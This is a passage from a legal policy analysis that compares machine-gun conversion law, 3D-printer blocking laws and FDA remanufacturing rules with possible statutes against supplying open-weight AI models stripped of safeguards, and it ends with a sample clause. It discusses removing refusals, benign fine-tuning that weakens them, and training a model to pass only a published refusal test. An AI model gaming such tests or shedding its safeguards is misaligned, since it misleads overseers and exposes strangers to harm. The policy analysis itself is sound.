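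Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often call an unfinished object by the name of what it will become, as when a writer calls an unfinished manuscript a novel or a shopper calls a box of flat-packed parts a table. An ATF tester had turned one of the kits, called "Buy Build Shoot", into a working pistol in 21 minutes, and Gorsuch thought the kit was a weapon in this sense. The Act also expressly includes starter guns, which cannot fire a bullet until someone converts them. Gorsuch reached a similar conclusion about unfinished frames, some of which ATF had treated as frames for decades.

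The decision is narrow because the manufacturers had challenged the whole rule, so the government only had to show that the Act covered some of the products. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) describes the holding as covering "at least some" weapon parts kits. A kit that needed days of skilled work could still fall outside the definition. Thomas objected in dissent that Congress had used the words about ready conversion for weapons but left them out of the clause on frames and receivers.

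Both cases depended much more on the wording of the statute than on how dangerous the products were. "May readily be converted" let ATF regulate a new product, but "a single function of the trigger" did not. The broader phrase would be risky in an AI law, though, because people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models so easily that almost any of them "may readily be converted". A legislature that used those words to ban models without safeguards might also ban the originals.

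### Switches spread despite the ban

Switches fit the federal definition without these difficulties, yet they have become common. Police recovered 658 conversion devices in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023, according to ATF's January 2025 firearms-trafficking assessment.

These numbers include only devices that police found, recognised and reported, so they do not measure how many exist or how often people fire guns fitted with them. A switch looks much like the ordinary plate it replaces, and officers have become better at spotting it. Better detection probably explains some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of a nearly ninefold rise in four years.

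Cheap imports made switches easy to get. Websites in China sold them for as little as about $20, often in mislabeled parcels, and in 2024 the Justice Department seized more than 350 web addresses connected with sales of switches and silencers. Investigators can intercept a parcel or trace a payment, but someone with a 3D printer needs only a design file and a small amount of plastic. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) reports that some printers now cost as little as several hundred dollars, and cites an industry estimate that the number of printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million.

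A possession offence with a ten-year maximum sentence therefore did not keep switches scarce once people could make them at home. It may still have made them scarcer than they would otherwise have been, since ordinary gun shops don't stock them and owners risk prison if they use one at a shooting range. A ban on possessing models with their safeguards removed would probably have less effect, because people can copy a model without a printer or plastic and use it without leaving home.

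### Pistols that are too easy to convert

Some states have turned to the companies that make the original pistols. In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 1127, which prohibits sales of certain semi-automatic handguns that people can easily convert, according to *Governor Newsom Signs First-In-The-Nation Legislation to Close DIY Machine Gun Loophole* (Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel, 2025). The law describes pistols with a cross-shaped trigger bar that a person can convert by hand, or with household tools, just by attaching a switch. This description closely matches Glock's design, though the law does not name the company. The restriction on dealers took effect in July 2026.

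Within weeks of the signing, Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its models and introduce a new line, the V Series. Gun reviewers reported that the usual switch did not fit the new pistols because their internal parts had changed. Glock said the change was meant to simplify its range. Chicago, New Jersey and Minnesota were also suing the company over switches, so the California law may have been only part of the reason. A redesigned switch may still work on the V Series.

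New York followed in May 2026 with a ban on selling convertible pistols, passed as part of the state budget (The Post-Journal, *‘Glock ban’ included in state budget*, 2026). NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that the ban applies whether or not anyone has a conversion device. The law is intended to work that way. Gabriel's office calls the ease of conversion a "deadly design flaw", which implies that the manufacturer should fix it before selling the pistol. Opponents see these laws as taking a very common handgun off the market because of what a small minority of owners do with it.

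Glock had parts it could redesign, but an AI developer under a similar law would need safeguards that people could not cheaply remove, and GLM-5.3 lacked such safeguards.

### Printers that refuse to print gun parts

Redesigning new pistols doesn't stop people from printing switches for older ones. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could eventually require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. Software would compare each design with a library of known parts and reject any that looked too similar. Like an AI model with safety training, such a printer would be a general-purpose tool with a built-in safeguard that some owners will want to remove.

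The gun-control groups behind these laws argue that people who cannot legally buy a gun, including children and convicted felons, can print one instead. The legislator who wrote California's bill cited Everytown's finding that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. That percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number. A federal report that Lieb cites counted nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in 2023 but gives no figure for how many were 3D-printed.

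Farrar writes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that supporters are relying on inconvenience to deter most would-be gunmakers, even if determined ones find a way round. Julian Chultarsky, who works for a company that develops shape-searching software, told Lieb that the technology was ready for this use. The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, but its representative Bill Decker told Lieb that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

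The software may also block harmless objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a part for converting a rifle. *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), in the trade publication Fabbaloo, argues that software cannot tell a gun barrel from a tube because the difference is the user's intent. AI models face much the same problem when a security tester and a criminal ask for identical code. Schneier's *3D Printer Surveillance* compares printer blocking with digital locks, since both are meant to stop a general-purpose machine from doing particular things.

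New York has not yet decided what the blocking software must do. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a working group has a year to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to write rules. If the group decides that blocking is not technically feasible, the state need not write rules until the group changes its mind. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans selling or delivering printers without blocking technology. The ban will begin a year after the rules appear, in 2029 or later. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences can ask the attorney general for permission to buy an unrestricted printer. Neither provision forbids owners from disabling the software, although the working group must consider how to make that harder.

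California came close to passing an anti-circumvention rule. The version of AB 2047 before the Senate committee in June would have made it a misdemeanour to "knowingly disable, deactivate, uninstall, or otherwise circumvent" the blocking technology with intent to manufacture firearms. It would also have criminalised supplying modified printers in order to help people make guns illegally. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported that this went further than similar bills in New York, Washington and Colorado.

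An unusually broad group opposed the bill, including the NRA, the California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, the San Diego chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, the repair company iFixit and several aerospace firms. Supporters included police chiefs, emergency physicians and a teachers' union.

Legislators removed the offence over the summer. It would probably have added little, because California already bans 3D printing guns without a state manufacturer's licence. A prosecutor who could prove that someone had disabled the software to make a gun could often charge them with making the gun or attempting to. An AI offence that applied only to people who removed safeguards to commit some other crime would probably add little for the same reason.

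AB 2047 became law on 26 September 2026, as CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reports, but it may never have any effect. From July 2027, the state's Justice Department must check every quarter whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and a ban on selling printers that don't meet them begins a year later. If no standard has been published by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Fabbaloo speculates that legislators knew the idea was unworkable but did not want to vote against a gun-safety bill. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026) calls the law a "phantom regulation", while Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) welcomes it as "groundbreaking".

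Many hobbyists run their printers on open-source firmware, free control software that anyone can modify. EFF argued that the original bill would in effect make this a crime. That seems exaggerated for any version that required intent to manufacture firearms, because someone who modifies firmware to print toys has no such intent. EFF's objection to the duties on manufacturers was stronger. One design listed in the June version would have made a printer accept instructions from only one approved program, which would have blocked other software even if using it was legal. Amendments allowed open-source tools that included compliant blocking software, but EFF considered the standards too vague and unrealistic for open-source developers to meet.

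The final California law does not mention open-source firmware, so an owner can install it at home. But once the sales ban begins, reselling the printer with that firmware installed could be illegal, and the final law lacks the June version's exemption for private sales of older printers. New York's law has no exemption for open-source firmware either, although the electronics company Adafruit had proposed one, according to Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful*.

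Both states also define blocking technology as measures "capable of ensuring" that a printer won't start a job until software has checked the design. On a strict reading, a printer fails this test if its owner can replace the firmware, even if nobody has done so. Regulators could therefore end up excluding open-source firmware even though neither legislature banned it. An AI law that required safeguards "capable of ensuring" refusal would have a similar effect on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads such a model can change it.

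## How do medical device rules treat people who alter a device?

American medical device law mainly regulates people who alter a device and then supply it to others or use it on paying patients. It is much less strict about private changes than gun law, which can punish someone just for keeping a converted pistol at home. Thousands of people with diabetes have built their own systems for controlling their insulin pumps, and the government has warned them about the dangers but has not treated them as criminals. A similar AI law would regulate anyone who passed on a model with its safeguards removed, but not someone who removed them at home and kept the model private.

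### Devices "held for sale"

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids people to do anything to a device that makes it "adulterated" or "misbranded" while it is "held for sale (whether or not the first sale)" after crossing a state border. The words in brackets extend the rule to resale, so it also covers a dealer in used scanners. A device is adulterated if, for example, dirty conditions may have contaminated it or its maker broke the quality rules. It is misbranded if its labelling misleads people, or if its maker failed to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the law required it. A violation can bring a year in prison, or three years if the person meant to defraud or mislead.

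The rule's reach depends on what counts as holding something for sale. Lindley Geborde made the drug GHB and gave it to teenagers at parties. GHB was not yet a controlled substance under federal law, so federal prosecutors charged him with misbranding a drug held for sale, arguing that the phrase covered anything a maker did not intend to consume himself. In *United States v. Geborde* (2002), the Ninth Circuit threw out all seven misbranding counts because the phrase "plainly contemplates a sale" and Geborde had never charged anyone for the drug.

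An AI law that borrowed these words would have the same gap. People who upload models with their safeguards removed to Hugging Face generally give them away, so the law would not cover them, however many strangers downloaded the files. A duty to register, however, can cover someone who makes no money. Geborde conceded that he had run an unregistered drug factory, and the court left him with a misdemeanour conviction for that.

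The same court read the phrase more broadly when a business was involved. Michael Kaplan, a urologist in Nevada, had his staff clean and reuse plastic needle guides that the manufacturer had labelled for single use. He argued that he had sold nothing, since his patients never owned the guides or took them home. In *United States v. Kaplan* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction and four-year sentence, reasoning that patients who paid for a biopsy were also paying for the products used up in it. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit cited Kaplan's case with approval in the case of another doctor, who had profited from procedures with a sinus device. According to Cooley's *Fourth Circuit Ruling Guts the Practice of Medicine Defense in FDA Cases* (2025), that court was only checking for plain error, because the doctor had not raised the argument properly at her trial.

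Kaplan's case leaves open whether the rules would cover an inference provider that runs stripped models. The provider's customers, like the patients in that case, pay to use something they never receive. But the judges stressed that a needle guide is used up in treatment, and they declined to decide about equipment that a clinic uses again and again, such as an MRI machine. A model is much more like the MRI machine, so a legislature that wanted to cover inference providers would do better to name them.

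### When a repair becomes remanufacturing

Independent firms often repair hospital pumps and scanners, so the FDA needs a way to tell a repair from a redesign. The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024), a nonbinding guidance document, defines servicing as repair or maintenance that returns a device to the safety and performance specifications its manufacturer set. Remanufacturing is work on a finished device that "significantly changes" those specifications or the device's intended use, even if the change is an improvement. The FDA judges a firm by the work it does, regardless of what the firm calls itself.

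The FDA has long held off enforcing its rules against independent firms that only service devices, as Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) explains, but it does enforce them against remanufacturers. In 2018 the agency reviewed complaints and reports of injuries and deaths allegedly caused by bad servicing, and concluded that most of them actually involved remanufacturing.

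The guidance also covers conduct similar to removing an AI safeguard. Under the guidance, a device's safety specifications generally include alarms, sensors and fail-safe mechanisms, and anyone who removes, modifies or bypasses a safety feature is probably remanufacturing the device.

One of the FDA's examples shows how the test works. An infusion pump has a rotor with small plastic rollers that press on a tube to push a drug along it. The rotor wears out and the manufacturer no longer supports it, so a technician fits an off-the-shelf rotor of the same size, with rollers that appear to be steel.

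The technician must first ask whether the new part touches the patient or any fluid that will touch the patient. It does not, because the rollers press only on the outside of the tube. Next he must ask whether he has added, removed or replaced a part. He has, so he must find out whether this significantly changes the pump. The pump still delivers the drug at the right rate, but a risk assessment shows that steel wears the tube out faster. The tube may therefore fail before its replacement is due, and the patient may get too little of the drug. This makes the repair remanufacturing.

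If the rotor had passed, the technician would still have had to ask whether his work created or changed any other risk. Bypassing an alarm would fail this test even if he had changed no parts. In a companion example, a technician replaces a pump's bent door with a stiffer one from another company. He finds that the pump is as accurate as it should be and poses no new risk, so his work counts only as servicing.

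The technician with the steel rollers meant no harm and may have thought he was fitting a better part. A test based only on results would be awkward to apply to AI models, because fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that fine-tuned a model to write medical notes could count as a remanufacturer without knowing it. The European Union's test, based on computing power, would exempt the hospital along with nearly everyone who strips a model of its safeguards.

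The FDA is stricter about software. It lists tasks that are probably safe, such as installing the manufacturer's updates, scanning for viruses or reinstalling the original program, and treats most other changes as likely remanufacturing. It does not apply the step-by-step test to software because engineers cannot estimate the chance of a software failure with ordinary statistics. This approach makes sense for a pump whose manufacturer writes all the updates, but applying it to open-weight models would classify almost everyone who fine-tunes one as a manufacturer.

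### The duties of a remanufacturer

A remanufacturer generally takes on the same duties as the original manufacturer. It must register with the FDA, list the device and, for most devices, run a quality system. It must relabel the device with its own details and a new identification number. It must also report any death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to, and any recall it makes to reduce a risk to health.

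Remanufacturers of many devices also need the FDA's authorisation first. For a moderate-risk device, they usually have to show that the altered version is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. For the riskiest devices, they have to supply scientific evidence that the altered version is safe and effective.

A supplier of stripped models could probably manage the registration, labelling and reports, but would struggle to get authorisation, because a stripped model lacks the safeguards that made the original acceptable. A scheme like this would keep most stripped models with dangerous capabilities off the market without an outright ban. A supplier with a good case, perhaps one that served only vetted security testers, could still apply. This is more flexible than the copyright system, with its three-year wait for exemptions, but it needs an agency with enough expertise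 and staff to decide applications before the models are out of date.

New quality rules that took effect on 2 February 2026 changed little of this. They replaced most of the old text with an international standard, ISO 13485, and the FDA adopted a new procedure for inspecting factories. The FDA kept the scope of the old rules, according to its *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). The eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* keeps the definition of a remanufacturer that the 2024 guidance relied on, and a breach of the rules still makes a device adulterated. Independent servicers are still not covered by the rules, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

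### Insulin pumps that patients reprogrammed

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it. Too little insulin lets acids build up in the blood, and too much can put a person in a coma. A pump can deliver insulin all day and a sensor under the skin can track blood sugar, but for years no product on the American market used the sensor's readings to adjust the dose continuously. Patients had to adjust the dose themselves, including at night.

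Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that linked a sensor to an older insulin pump and adjusted the dose automatically. They published the code in 2015, and by 2022 thousands of people around the world were using such systems, The Hospitalist (2022) reports. The older pumps were useful because they accepted radio commands from other equipment, but this openness is also a security weakness. Healio's *As DIY ‘loopers’ reinvent artificial pancreas, endocrinologists confront safety, liability concerns* (2018) describes an online community of patients and parents who did not want to wait for companies to build what they needed.

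The definition of a remanufacturer covers "any person", so read literally, it includes a patient who reprograms her own pump. But she is not holding the pump for sale, and the duties to register and seek clearance are aimed at those who put devices on the market. The volunteers who write the software mostly publish code and instructions, and each user builds the finished system. Making no money doesn't guarantee that this is legal, because Geborde made none and still had a duty to register. The Daily Beast's *People With Diabetes Are Building Their Own Home Brewed Medical Devices* is therefore too confident when it calls the a volunteers' work "completely legal" as long as they don't try to make money. Their position depends partly on nobody having tested it in court.

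In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after receiving a report of a patient who had an insulin overdose and needed medical attention after combining an illegally marketed sensor with an unauthorised dosing system. The agency accused companies of illegal marketing but only advised patients to use authorised products and talk to their doctors. Three of the patient projects said in a joint reply that the incident had happened outside the United States, according to AJMC. One overdose is weak evidence of how often such systems fail, because nobody knew exactly how many people were using them or how many failures went unreported.

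Better evidence came from a randomised trial in New Zealand, *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The trial assigned 44 people to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. About half were children aged 7 to 15. The main measure was the share of time their blood sugar stayed between 3.9 and 10.0 millimoles per litre during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

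In the open-source group, that share rose from 61.2% to 71.2%, while in the other group it fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or a dangerous build-up of acids. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

That is a large benefit, but the trial compared automatic dosing with none, so it could not show that the open-source system was as good as a commercial one. The participants also used new pumps supplied for the trial, not old ones they had reprogrammed. And 44 people over six months are too few to reveal a fault that might kill one user in several thousand.

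Other studies fill some of these gaps. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had set up Loop, another patient-built system, for themselves. Their time in the target range rose from 67% to 73%, although volunteers are probably more careful than most people. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of young patients in British Columbia and found that open-source systems controlled blood sugar about as well as a commercial one.

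In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that began as the patients' Loop. Tidepool, a non-profit whose staff helped write the 2021 study, had taken on a manufacturer's duties to supply it. The clearance covers only Tidepool's version, so people who build their own still lack the FDA's approval. If the law had banned patients from altering their pumps, Lewis and the volunteers would have broken it for years while developing something the FDA later accepted.

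### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Normally a manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before significantly changing a device. This requirement is a poor fit for software that its developer retrains regularly. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and two years later the agency issued final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

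Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours on lung scans and wants to retrain it each year on images from newer scanners. Its plan would describe the planned changes, the data and tests it will use, the scores each new version must reach, and the risks. The company needs no new application to release a version that follows the plan and reaches those scores. The plan does not cover a version that falls short. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

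A similar plan could let people adapt an open-weight model within tested limits. A developer might publish a set of dangerous requests and the share of them that any altered version must still refuse. The hospital that fine-tuned a model for medical notes could run the test, keep the result and, if the model passed, lawfully publish its version. This would also reduce the problem of accidental remanufacturing, since the hospital could check whether its changes had weakened the model's refusals.

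However, an FDA plan binds one company that the agency can inspect, whereas thousands of strangers would have to test their own changes to a model. Somebody could also train a model to refuse only the published test requests. Regulators could keep some requests secret and run those tests themselves, but then each release would have to wait for the regulators.

### The lock on the repair manual

A technician may have to break a digital lock to reach a medical device's diagnostic software, even just to restore the device. In 2021 the Librarian of Congress exempted people who do this for diagnosis, maintenance or repair from the copyright ban on breaking locks. The exemption defines repair as returning the device to its original specifications, so it covers roughly what the FDA counts as servicing. It does not protect someone who breaks the lock to make the device do something new.

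Two manufacturers' associations, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance and AdvaMed, sued the Library of Congress over the exemption in 2022, arguing that commercial repair firms were not making fair use of the software and that the exemption put patients at risk. The FDA had already told the Copyright Office that it did not think such an exemption would necessarily make devices more vulnerable to cyberattack. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2023 because she considered the Library immune from this kind of suit. In June 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed her decision and sent the case back, without deciding whether the exemption was sound. The exemption's renewal was still in doubt in October 2026.

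The manufacturers' safety argument may be sincere, but they also earn money from repairs, and a lock that keeps out careless technicians also keeps out competitors. Patients have faced the same mix of motives, for example when a company used a copyright notice against code for its glucose sensor. A repair exemption would be of little use to people who alter AI models. A user tired of needless refusals does not want to restore the model to its original specifications, because those include the refusals.

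### Who bears the risk of a private change?

A patient who makes a mistake when altering her insulin software is likely to hurt herself. She might also hurt others if she passes out while driving, and parents take the risk for a child too young to consent. But the person who chooses the alteration, or her family, usually bears most of the danger and gets most of the benefit. This is a good reason for regulators to advise her and otherwise leave her alone.

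It is a bad reason for ignoring someone who removes a model's safeguards at home. If that person wants help to attack a hospital's computers or make a poison, the victims will be strangers who did not consent to the risk. A legislature that copied the medical device rules because they seem to work would also copy an exemption whose main justification does not apply to AI models.

There is still a case for banning supply first, because supply is easier to police than private stripping and puts stripped models in far more hands. But the ban would have to cover free supply as well as paid, because a rule limited to models "held for sale" would miss most of the uploads that matter. Even the broader ban would leave the method for stripping models in circulation. Lewis's code let thousands of patients build their own systems without anybody selling them one, and free stripping software similarly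 lets users strip models at home.

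## How would a statute define a safeguard and its removal?

A ban on supplying stripped models would still have to define what counts as a safeguard and what counts as removing one. The older laws cover things that are easier to test. An examiner can check whether a disc plays without a key, weigh the soot from an exhaust pipe, or pull a trigger and count the shots. There is no equally simple test for whether a model has lost its safeguards.

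### What the law would protect

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts technical safeguards for open-weight models into five groups by stage: choice of training data, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after release. People can strip out safety training but cannot remove an evaluation that the developer ran before release. Monitoring on the developer's computers does not cover copies that users run on their own machines, even unaltered ones.

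Separate filters are the hardest to classify. If a developer publishes a model with a small program that screens its answers, a user who downloads only the weights has removed a safeguard if the law protects the whole package, but not if it protects only the model. European law has a similar problem because it puts different duties on AI "models" and AI "systems". According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), it leaves unclear where a system's boundaries lie when a product combines several components. A criminal statute would do better to protect the safeguards in the weights, and to cover separate filters only when a company runs the model for customers and controls the filters itself.

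A court also needs a record of how the safeguard worked before the change. For vehicles, the EPA's *Aftermarket Defeat Devices and Tampering are Illegal and Undermine Vehicle Emissions Controls* (2020) explains that the protected features include the specifications of the prototype the manufacturer tested. Open-weight models have no certified baseline, so a prosecutor would have to rely on whatever tests the developer or outsiders had run. Some models, like the one Mistral released unmoderated in 2023, would have almost no safeguards to record.

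### Refusal is a matter of degree

The tests of GLM-5.3 showed that a model with working safeguards still answers some dangerous requests and that a stripped model still refuses a few. A statute would therefore have to define removal as a drop of a certain size in the share of dangerous requests the model refuses, and the measured drop depends on how testers score the answers.

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used another AI model to grade each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and reported both the average grade and the share of answers graded 5. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses a benchmark from the same group but records only whether a judge model considers each answer unsafe. Suppose a model used to refuse everything, scoring 1 each time, and after a change it gives vague but partly useful answers that all score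 3. Its average grade has tripled but its share of 5s is still zero, so the prosecution would cite the average and the defence the share.

Chance also affects measured refusal rates. Suppose a model refused 90 of 100 dangerous requests before a change and 80 of 100 afterwards. If testers drew a fresh random set of requests each time, the margin of error on that ten-point fall would be about ten points either way, so the true change could be close to zero. With 1,000 requests in each test, the margin would shrink to about three points. If a statute set a limit without saying how many requests the test must contain, defendants could argue in every close case that the measured fall was due to chance.

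A model can also become more dangerous while refusing as often as before. For example, a developer might keep research on dangerous viruses out of the training data, and someone else might later fine-tune the model on that research. The refusal rate might not change, but an attacker who got past the refusals could get more help from the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fine-tuning a model for harmful applications separately from undoing its safety training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) similarly treats better capabilities and weaker safety features as different sources of risk.

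A legislature could treat a model's lack of certain knowledge as a safeguard and forbid people to add that knowledge. But the ban might cover a university that trained a model on ordinary virology, and Williams and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate data about biological weapons from general biological data. A ban on removing refusals is narrower and easier to obey, but it would still allow people to add the missing knowledge.

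### Losing a safeguard by accident

Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned models, found it in some of them but not others. A rule with no intent requirement would therefore make offenders of people who did not know their model's refusals had weakened. To be safe, everyone who fine-tuned a model would have to test its refusals before using or sharing it. A large company could afford that testing, but many volunteers and small firms would either ignore the rule or stop publishing their work.

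Medical device rules cover accidental changes. The FDA advises firms to evaluate even work they did not expect to affect a device's safety, and Wilder (2024), in *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices, Final Guidance*, repeated the advice for software. This is reasonable for a business that repairs infusion pumps, because it already keeps records and a significant change usually creates regulatory duties. It would be harsh to bring a criminal charge on the same basis against someone who accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by teaching it to write recipes.

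Requiring proof that a person meant to remove the safeguards would protect the recipe writer, but it would also let a company keep selling access to a model after discovering that its fine-tuning had accidentally destroyed the model's refusals. A rule on supply would be better based on what the supplier knew when they handed the model over, because someone who learns of an accidental loss can still repair the model or withdraw it.

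### Four old tests and four new cases

Each of the older laws offers a ready-made test, and the following invented cases show how differently the tests would work for AI models.

- A retailer fine-tunes a model on transcripts of polite customer calls so that it can answer questions about deliveries. The retailer never tests refusals, which fall from 90% of dangerous requests to 75%.
- A security company trains a model on attack code and, in the same training run, teaches it to stop refusing hacking requests. Only its own staff use the model, on networks whose owners have agreed.
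- An anonymous uploader runs a ready-made program that deletes a model's refusals, then posts the result for anyone to download.
- A laboratory runs the same program on the same model to measure how much it could help an attacker. Staff keep the copy on an isolated computer and delete it afterwards.

Three of the four tests come from rules about tools or parts, so they need some adapting to apply to model weights. The simplest way is to treat each person's change to the weights as the "part" and ask whether the test covers it, leaving aside exemptions and what each person knew.

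| Case | "Primarily designed" to defeat a safeguard (copyright law) | Defeating one is "a principal effect" (clean-air law) | Designed "solely and exclusively" to defeat one (gun law) | Significant change to safety specifications (device rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | No | Arguable | No | Yes, if 75% is below the specification |
| Security company | Arguable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uploader | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
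| Laboratory | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |

The tests give different answers for the retailer because some depend on purpose and others on results. The retailer designed its change to answer questions about deliveries, so "primarily designed" does not cover it. That purpose is irrelevant under the device test. The FDA generally considers a change significant if testing or a risk assessment puts the device outside the original manufacturer's specifications, or if the change adds a risk or significantly modifies an existing one. A change that raises the share of dangerous requests a model answers from 10% to 25% could easily meet that description.

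A "principal effect" test also depends on results, but a court would have to decide whether a 15-point drop in refusals was a principal effect of the retailer's training or a minor one. The "should know" standard in clean-air law might also become stricter for models even if its wording stayed the same, because a prosecutor can more easily argue that a retailer should have checked as more people learn that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

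The European Union's rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, is a variation on the device test. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is "substantial" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's legal compliance or changes its intended purpose. A similar rule for open-weight models could exempt the retailer if the developer's assessment had covered fine-tuning for customer service. Read literally, though, it could also exempt the uploader, because a candid developer would foresee that strangers will remove its model's safeguards. The rule would have to exempt only the changes that the developer had tested and accepted in its assessment, not every change it had foreseen.

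The phrase "solely and exclusively" does not cover the security company, because its training run also taught the model new skills. Any uploader could avoid the phrase in the same way, by mixing some cookery lessons into the training that removes a model's refusals and saying that the change had a second purpose. "Primarily designed" is harder to evade this way, since a court can ask which purpose mattered more. The answer is uncertain for the security company, because both parts of its training served the same job.

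Every test gives the same result for the uploader and the laboratory because they made the same change to the same model with the same program. The "solely and exclusively" test is arguable in both cases because such programs have other uses, such as research. But the uploader then gave the modified model to strangers, while the laboratory deleted it. No definition of removal can distinguish the two by itself, so the law has to either focus on supply or exempt certain people from a ban on removal.

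Williams and colleagues assess a similar approach, which would regulate people who modify models according to whether they altered the safety features. They suggest that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. They think this criterion is a relatively good sign of some risks and relatively easy to measure, but that it does not show how large the alteration was and may be too strict. They are probably too optimistic about measurement, because although anyone can compare two files and see that the weights differ, only testing the model's answers can show that the change weakened its safeguards.

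### A sample clause

A legislature that wanted to cover the uploader and leave the other three alone might start with something like this:

> (1) A person must not supply a weakened model to the public, or to a customer whose identity and purpose the person has not checked, if the person knows that the model's safeguards are substantially weaker than they were at release. (2) A weakened model is a listed model whose refusal rate on the Agency's reference requests, as supplied, is at least 20 percentage points lower than that of the version the Agency tested at release. (3) The Agency may list a model only if tests with its refusals removed show that it gives substantial help towards killing many people or disabling essential services. (4) A person supplies a weakened model by running it for others, or by supplying an add-on file that weakens a listed model when the two run together. (5) A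 person does not break this rule if they ran the Agency's public test before supplying the model, recorded a fall in its refusal rate of less than 20 percentage points, and had not trained the model to pass the test.

The mental element in paragraph (1) requires the supplier to know that the safeguards are substantially weaker, but not to know the exact score. If knowledge of the score were required, an uploader could escape liability by never running a test. Someone who advertises a model as "uncensored" could hardly deny knowing that its safeguards are weaker. The requirement resembles the knowledge requirement for machine guns.

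Paragraph (3) sets a capability threshold that exempts the great majority of models, which could do little harm even without safeguards. Because models are tested with their refusals removed, the agency's testers would have to remove them, as the hypothetical laboratory did.

The European Union uses a threshold that is quicker to apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is presumed to have the most advanced capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer may argue that its model is less capable, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The number of calculations is easy to check on the day of release, but Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that smaller models that people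 can run and modify at home may fall below such thresholds. Testing would find a small but dangerous model that the threshold missed, but it takes longer, and copies stripped of their safeguards could circulate lawfully until the agency finished.

Paragraph (2) contains the measured baseline. "As supplied" should mean the weights alone when a person gives someone else the model file, since nobody knows whether the recipient will run a filter. When a company runs the model itself, the term should also cover the company's filters. A retailer whose fine-tuning had destroyed a model's refusals could then comply by adding a filter that refused the same requests, without retraining the model.

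Paragraph (5) borrows from clean-air enforcement. The EPA generally takes no action against someone who has a reasonable basis for knowing that a part will not worsen emissions. One accepted basis is that the modified vehicle still meets emissions standards on the tests the manufacturer used to certify it. A similar promise would let people who fine-tune models know in advance that they are safe from enforcement.

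### What the clause catches and misses

The clause would cover the anonymous uploader, provided the agency had listed the model. If GLM-5.3 had been on the list, its stripped version would have far exceeded the limit, since its refusals fell by 78 to 88 points in the public tests. The clause would also cover a company like Abliteration unless it checked who its customers were and what they wanted. It would not cover the retailer, because the 15-point fall in its model's refusals is below the limit, and the retailer does not know about the fall in any case. It would not cover the security company or the laboratory either, because neither supplies the model to anyone.

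Comparing each model with the version at release also accounts for a series of small changes. Suppose three people fine-tune a model in turn, and each lowers its refusal rate by eight points. The third version is then 24 points below the original and counts as weakened, even though no one person changed much. The FDA likewise compares a medical device that has been changed several times with the one the manufacturer first marketed. The third person might reasonably object to being blamed for other people's changes, but could have found the problem by running the public test.

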